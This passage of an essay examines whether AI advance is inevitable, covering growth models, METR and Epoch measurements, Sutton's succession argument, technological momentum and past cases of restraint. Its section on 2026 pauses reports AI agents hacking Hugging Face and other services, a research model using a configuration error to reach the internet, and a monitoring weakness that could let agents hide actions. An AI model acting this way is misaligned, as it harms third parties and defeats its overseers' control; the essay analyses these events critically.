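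Later growth has been slower than the preferred version predicted. By its formula, the economy should have been doubling every 12 or 13 years by about 2020, but according to Roodman's figures, the doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years.

In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson predicted that within a century or so the economy would switch, over about five years, to doubling every month or faster. One commenter objected that this was not much of a prediction, because most of its readers would be dead before they could check it.

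### Is the next transition like the last ones?

Hanson's forecast depends on a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the next one to serve as a guide. An insurer uses a reference class when it bases a young driver's premium on the records of other young drivers. In 2008 Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether past transitions form such a class. The debate was later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

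Yudkowsky accepts that past cases are the best guide when the causes stay the same. People planning a building project, for example, should look at how long similar projects took, because their own plans tend to be too optimistic. But he thinks this method fails when the causes change. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, depended on human engineers who all thought at roughly the same speed. If minds that ran a million times faster took over the work, he would expect progress to speed up, however steady the trend had been. He criticises Kurzweil for extending the trend well past the point where machines would do the engineering.

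His most striking example is the first molecule that copied itself. Nothing in the previous nine billion years of stars and planets would have suggested that life was about to begin. Someone could have predicted the molecule's effects only by understanding how copying and selection work.

Earlier in the exchange, Hanson cited Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and linked documents in 1968. Engelbart planned to use better computer tools to build still better ones, which sounds like the start of a runaway process, but his team lost most of its funding within a few years. Hanson argued that tools usually need thousands of small improvements from a large community, so a few key insights rarely put one group far ahead. He thought there was less than a 1% chance that a single AI would suddenly go from almost no power to overwhelming power, while Yudkowsky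 seemed to put it above 10%.

They disagreed less about trends than this suggests. Hanson saw a 25% to 50% chance that his series of growth modes would not continue as before, and he listed among their points of agreement that long-term trends are weak evidence.

Yudkowsky makes the stronger case in the argument over Hanson's growth modes. Hanson's forecast rests on just three speed-ups, and the earliest compares the growth of animal brains with the growth of a human economy. If the largest brains grew through a passive trend, with lineages spreading at random away from a lower limit on size, their growth had little in common with the growth of farms competing for land. Hanson also chose the transitions after seeing the data. But Yudkowsky, who reasons about causes instead, can predict only which direction a change will push progress, not when the change will come or how large it will be.

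Hanson expected engineers to copy human brains in software first, and Yudkowsky thought it more likely that programmers would write an AI by hand. Neither foresaw that the most capable systems of 2026 would learn mainly from human text.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

If AI comes to do AI research, each improvement could help produce the next, and many people expect this feedback to cause rapid acceleration. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that fast growth would then last long enough to take it far beyond that level. He points out that many things grow explosively for a while and then level off, and he uses the 1960 population forecast as an example.

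One of his main reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. In the United States, a billion dollars of research in today's money led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Computer chips kept improving, but the research needed to maintain Moore's law increased 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.

Diminishing returns don't by themselves rule out accelerating AI progress. We also need to know whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of the research. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled in capacity about 21 times over that period, so the 18-fold increase in difficulty means each doubling made the next only about 14% harder. Suppose AI research behaves similarly, and AI does the research. If each doubling of AI's ability adds 50% to the total research effort, progress speeds up, because effort grows faster than difficulty. If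 each doubling adds only 10%, progress slows down.

Other obstacles could still hold progress back. In an earlier version of his paper, Thorstad (2022) borrows an argument from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine tenths of a process can be sped up without limit but the last tenth can't be sped up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. In AI research, the part that can't be sped up might be building chip factories or waiting for large experiments to finish.

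This feedback is also a better reason to take hyperbolic growth seriously than how well any curve fits the data. Population growth slowed because extra output stopped producing extra people. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson considers whether AI could restore the link. A richer economy could build more computers, and if the AI running on them could do the work of researchers, more output would again mean more minds looking for ideas, without the 25-year wait for a new generation to grow up. The argument depends on what AI can do, though, and would be just as strong if growth had been steady for the last 10,000 years.

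### Measuring AI directly

Several organisations now measure the pace of AI, so forecasters don't have to infer it from the history of farming. One of them, the research organisation METR, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. It uses the results to estimate each model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

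METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a time horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours. Anthropic's next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons.

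The choice of trend makes a large difference even over a few years. A working year is about 2,000 hours, between seven and eight doublings from a 12-hour horizon. If the horizon doubles every 89 days, models should reach 2,000 hours around the end of 2027. If it doubles every 196 days, they should reach it in early 2030. Even then, they would fail half the time on tasks of that length, and METR's tasks have clearer instructions and measures of success than most jobs.

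The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines scores from many tests into one scale. The best score rose from about 126 with GPT-4 to 150 with GPT-5 and 167 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI finds that progress sped up by about 90% after April 2024 and has since continued at roughly 14 or 15 points a year.

Epoch AI's index can rise in a straight line while METR's measure repeatedly doubles, because a point on the index has no fixed meaning outside it. Both measures show that progress sped up around 2024. This could be the start of a continuing acceleration, or a one-time increase in pace when developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering. Under hyperbolic growth, the doubling time should keep shrinking. The index shows no sign of that since 2024, and we can't tell from METR's measure because its tasks have become too easy for the best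 models.

The evolutionary argument adds nothing to these measurements for predicting the pace of AI over the next year or two. How long cells took to evolve gives us no reason to prefer a doubling time of 89 days to one of 196 days.

Over a few decades, economic history is somewhat more useful. Growth of about 3% a year feels normal, but it would have seemed impossible to a medieval farmer, so we shouldn't treat it as a permanent ceiling. How far a forecast should depart from 3% is a matter of judgment. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight to give the past, and whether thousands of years of acceleration should count for more than the recent slowdown. Estimates of how much computing evolution used, such as Cotra's, span too many powers of ten to narrow the date.

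The history of life and culture supports only a very general expectation about the coming centuries, which is that a new way of storing and using information could make change far faster, as has sometimes happened before. But the main effects can also take a very long time to appear. More than a billion years passed between the first complex cells and the first large animals.

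## Whether AI can be slowed or steered, and whether it should be welcomed

Even if no long-run trend guarantees that AI will keep advancing, the other two kinds of momentum could still apply. Competition could push AI forward, and sunk investment and dependence could make it hard to stop. Competition has shaped both living things and states, so a defender of premise 5 can argue that it will keep AI advancing too, whatever people want.

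### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that AI, or humans augmented with AI, will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He gave four reasons:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how the world should be run.
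2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four. The first is true, but countries can agree on one thing while disagreeing about most others. In 1987, during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union both signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The prospects for an AI agreement depend a lot on how many parties would have to join. If each has a 90% chance of keeping its word, the chance that all of them do is 73% with three parties but only 4% with thirty. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models today, which makes an agreement easier, but cheaper computing would let more parties in.

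The record of independent invention supports Sutton's second claim, but his argument may not need that claim, because developers have already built very capable systems without knowing how intelligence works.

His third claim is technically plausible, because nothing suggests that human ability is a natural limit for machines. Chess programs surpassed human players decades ago. But researchers will build superintelligence only if nobody stops them, so he assumes that no agreement to stop them will hold.

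The fourth is the most doubtful, at least for the next few decades. Humans dominate chimpanzees largely because we are more intelligent, but the cleverest people rarely run countries. Laws, elections and armies do much to determine who controls resources, and an AI system can't legally own any. AI is more likely to gain power because people hand decisions over to it. An investment fund might let AI choose its shares because clients keep leaving for funds that do. Competition would then be the main reason AI gained power, and intelligence would matter because it makes handing over the decision profitable.

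Even if Sutton is right about all four points, his argument doesn't establish when succession would happen, and it would be just as sound if succession took 10,000 years. A future in which people use AI to improve themselves and stay in charge would also fit his argument. Sutton accepts that some of these outcomes would be much better than others, so how people steer AI would still matter a great deal.

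### Pressure from rivals

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has studied how competition limits people's choices about technology. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he responds to the old saying that technology only opens a door: "it's military economic competition that forces us through". He argues that once one group gains an advantage from a new technology, the others have to adopt it or lose resources to that group. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion.

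Many sociologists and historians of technology disagree with this picture, because when they study an invention closely they find people making choices. In the late nineteenth century, sports cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men wanted different things from a bicycle, and nobody knew which designs would survive. Dafoe thinks these scholars were asking a different question. Cyclists could change the shape of the bicycle, but a country would have found it much harder to do without railways when all its neighbours were building them.

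Competition can favour caution as well as recklessness. A company whose AI breaks into other firms' computers may lose customers and face lawsuits, so it has a selfish reason to be careful. That reason is much weaker when the harm falls on people who can't sue or take their business elsewhere.

### Technological momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes developed "technological momentum" in *Networks of Power* (1983), a study of early electricity systems. *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline* (Sovacool, Lovell and Ting, 2018) quotes his definition, in which momentum belongs to a mass of machines, companies, government agencies, professional societies and schools. Companies can recover the money they spent only by using what they built. Engineers have trained for the existing design, and regulators have written rules around it. Hughes argued that society shapes a young system more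 easily than an old one, and that systems do more to shape society as they age.

Cars in the United States are a familiar example. *Momentum*, an essay on Hughes's idea, describes how Americans built distant suburbs and dismantled public transport once they had cars. People then needed cars to get to work, even if they would have preferred a tram.

Hughes did not think that technology drives itself. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems* (1991), he compares electricity in Chicago and London early in the twentieth century. Chicago had a single system with a few large power stations. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities and 49 types of supply system, so a Londoner might use one kind of electricity to make toast and another to light the office. British engineers were as capable as American ones, but Parliament had passed laws protecting the authority of local governments,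 which couldn't regulate a system that stretched beyond their borders. As a result, Londoners paid more for electricity.

Even mature systems can decline. Hughes thought that only an event as large as a war could break their momentum, but Sovacool and colleagues describe how regulation and social movements can also break it when technology is changing too. One of their examples is British coal, which supplied about 40% of Britain's electricity in 2012. Britain was able to close its last coal power station in 2024 because gas and wind had replaced coal. Anyone who wanted to phase out AI would similarly need a substitute for it, or people willing to go without.

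AI is gaining this kind of momentum as companies build data centres and reorganise work around it. But organisations can depend on AI without needing it to improve. A hospital that relies on a model to write its records would suffer if the model disappeared, but it could manage if nobody trained a more capable one. The pressure to improve AI comes more from competition and from investors who have paid for growth that hasn't happened yet. Chips also go out of date within a few years, whereas a suburb can last a century, so companies have to keep deciding whether to reinvest.

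Dafoe suspects that people often exaggerate how much early choices lock in a technology. To the extent that Hughes was right, though, his theory is a reason to act early. Acting early is difficult because, as the British scholar David Collingridge observed in 1980, people usually don't understand a technology's effects until it has become hard to change.

### When people have held back

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species. Some worried that putting new genes into laboratory bacteria might create new diseases, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, which they did. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with a few lawyers and journalists (Greenfieldboyce, 2025, *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*). The scientists agreed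 to resume most of the work under safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. Some experiments had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

Restraint was fairly easy because the field was small, it depended heavily on public funding, and the scientists expected to resume work soon. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended the conference, recalls in WBHM's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* that participants were "mostly worked up about how exciting it will be to do the work". Commercial interest had already begun, and Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the pause.

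The pause lasted months, and regulators relaxed the rules within a few years when the feared accidents did not happen. Cobb (2025) points out in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that microbes with added genes now make insulin. Asilomar therefore made genetic engineering safer without stopping it. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that its legacy is the idea that scientists should regulate themselves, rather than any particular rule.

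Limits on human germline editing, which makes genetic changes that children inherit, have lasted longer. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 countries prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, a few with exceptions. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke the taboo in 2018, when he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

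Countries have lost little from the ban so far. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead, and a country that edited its children's genes would wait decades for any advantage. Restraint may get harder as the technique becomes safer, and in 2025 new American companies announced plans to research it.

Nuclear weapons are a much harder case, because they give a country an obvious military advantage. Fear of a German bomb led the United States to build one. When it became clear in late 1944 that Germany had no serious programme, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but nearly everyone else stayed and the work continued.

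Countries did later limit the spread of these weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine do today. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. Making the material for a bomb takes large plants that inspectors can look for, and the countries that already had bombs shared an interest in keeping others from getting them. But the restraint came after the invention, and it has weakened. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

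Training the most capable AI models takes enormous data centres, which are as hard to hide as nuclear weapons facilities. That helps with enforcing limits, but checking what happens inside the data centres is more difficult. One training a dangerous model may look much like one answering customers' questions, and a finished model is easy to copy onto a few hard drives. Unlike nuclear weapons or edited embryos, AI also earns money at every stage of its development.

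### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A single company can defend this rule, since pausing might only let a less careful rival get ahead. But if every company followed it, none would pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

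Companies did stop some of their work later that year. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July also broke into four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its security and monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced this in August, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI wrote that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It started the large run on 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar pause, lasting several weeks, in its riskier training environments.

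In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after blocking internet access and having teams of AI agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

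These decisions are good evidence against the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop, but much weaker evidence that anyone can slow AI for long. Each company paused only its own work and resumed training within weeks. Even if OpenAI's pause had halted all its progress, the company would have lost only two weeks, less than a sixth of the 89 days in which METR found that the time horizon of AI models doubled. Shelving a release keeps a risky product away from customers, but the company still has the model and what it learned by building it.

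To change the course of AI permanently, companies would need limits that also bind their rivals, that outsiders can check, and that stay in force after engineers fix the latest fault. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something closer to this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators based inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Evaluators alone don't slow development, and coordination requires other companies to take part.

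Outside checking has also only just begun. METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, said on 22 October that a pilot review had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

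An agreement that binds rivals would probably need governments to enforce it, and the US government was unwilling. CBS News's *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026) quotes President Trump as saying the country is "not going to be putting on brakes".

Companies give up less by steering AI than by stopping it, because they can keep most of the benefits. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. For example, a company could invest in tools that help workers rather than agents that replace them, and a government could tax the agents or subsidise the tools. London's electricity shows that laws can shape a technology this way, but that the result may cost more. If replacing workers is much cheaper than helping them, companies that choose to help will face the same competition as companies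 that pause.

Beliefs about inevitability can affect the outcome too. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two scholars who observe that influential people's belief that technology drives history has real consequences. If each company is sure its rivals will never slow down, none has much reason to propose an agreement, and their prediction comes true.

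### From "natural" to "good"

Some people think we should welcome AI successors even if we could prevent them. Moravec expected people to benefit from their machines' work for a while and then fade away like elderly parents. Most parents hope their children will go further than they did. If machines carried on our science and art in places where no human body could survive, much of what we value about humanity could last far longer than humanity itself. And if a machine could feel joy and care about its friends, being made of silicon does not seem like a good reason for its happiness to count for less.

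Sutton adds that humanity's record is poor, and that we shouldn't feel that being here first entitles us to have the future go our way. He sees AI as part of a great transition from things that replicate to things that are designed. He says that parents can have an intelligent child without understanding intelligence, while designers can understand and change what they make. He thinks we can choose whether to regard AI systems as our offspring.

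The effective accelerationists, an online movement that began in 2022, appeal more directly to nature. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and co-founder of the movement, argues that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture and use more energy. In the movement's early writings, he and his co-founders urge civilisation to follow this "will of the universe" by growing, and say they have no special loyalty to biological life.

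Patel's main reply to Sutton is that kinship isn't enough. The Nazis were human, and we would be horrified to learn that the next generation would be like them. He compares shaping AI to raising children, whom we can teach to be honest without planning their careers. The comparison has limits, because children don't usually push their parents aside, and billions of people alive now have plans of their own. No one knows whether machines can feel anything, and if they can't, they might continue our science with nobody left to enjoy it.

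Sutton's claim about design doesn't fit current AI very well. Developers train their models on huge amounts of data and can't fully explain what the models have learned, so in this respect developers are more like parents than he suggests.

He also says that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable. People can accept a change voluntarily only if they can refuse it, and they can't refuse it if the most intelligent beings will gain power whatever anyone wants.

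The appeal to nature has a separate problem. In 1740 the Scottish philosopher David Hume observed that writers on morality often moved from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining how. The argument "AI is the next stage of evolution, so we ought to welcome it" does the same, because it leaves out the premise that we ought to welcome whatever evolution produces next. That premise would also require us to welcome a new strain of plague, which hardly anyone thinks we should do.

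An accelerationist could supply a different premise, for example that using more energy is good in itself. But a forest fire uses energy very quickly, and we still put it out. If energy use is good because it supports knowledge or happiness, those are the goals, and we have to ask whether a particular kind of AI would serve them.

The English biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's most famous defender, said in his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics* that "the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist." He also warned against confusing the fittest with the best. If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest organisms there might be lichens and microbes. Huxley thought that societies make moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence, much as a gardener pulls up weeds that would otherwise take over. His argument applies equally to people who reject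 AI because it is unnatural, since being unnatural doesn't make it bad.

Evolution can still help us predict the results of competition, and we can then decide whether we want them. Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* imagines two countries run by AI, in which people no longer contribute much to the economy. One provides for its citizens' every need. The other spends less on its citizens and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and may eventually take over the first. It might then decide to do without its own people too. The article concludes that humans should try to stay economically relevant.

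A small difference in growth would be enough, given time. If the caring country grew by 5% a year and the other by 6%, the second economy would be about 2.6 times as large after a century and more than 100 times as large after five centuries. But rich countries today spend a great deal on pensioners without being conquered by countries that don't, partly because they have allies and weapons.

The article also suggests, much as Agüera y Arcas does, that people might keep a niche. Machines don't need oxygen or food, so they might leave Earth to us and mine the outer planets. But they would probably start with Earth's energy and minerals because those are closer.

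Staying relevant is sensible advice, but competition makes it hard to follow. If machines do a job better and more cheaply, a country that keeps people in that job will fall behind one that doesn't, unless the two have agreed on limits and can check each other's compliance.
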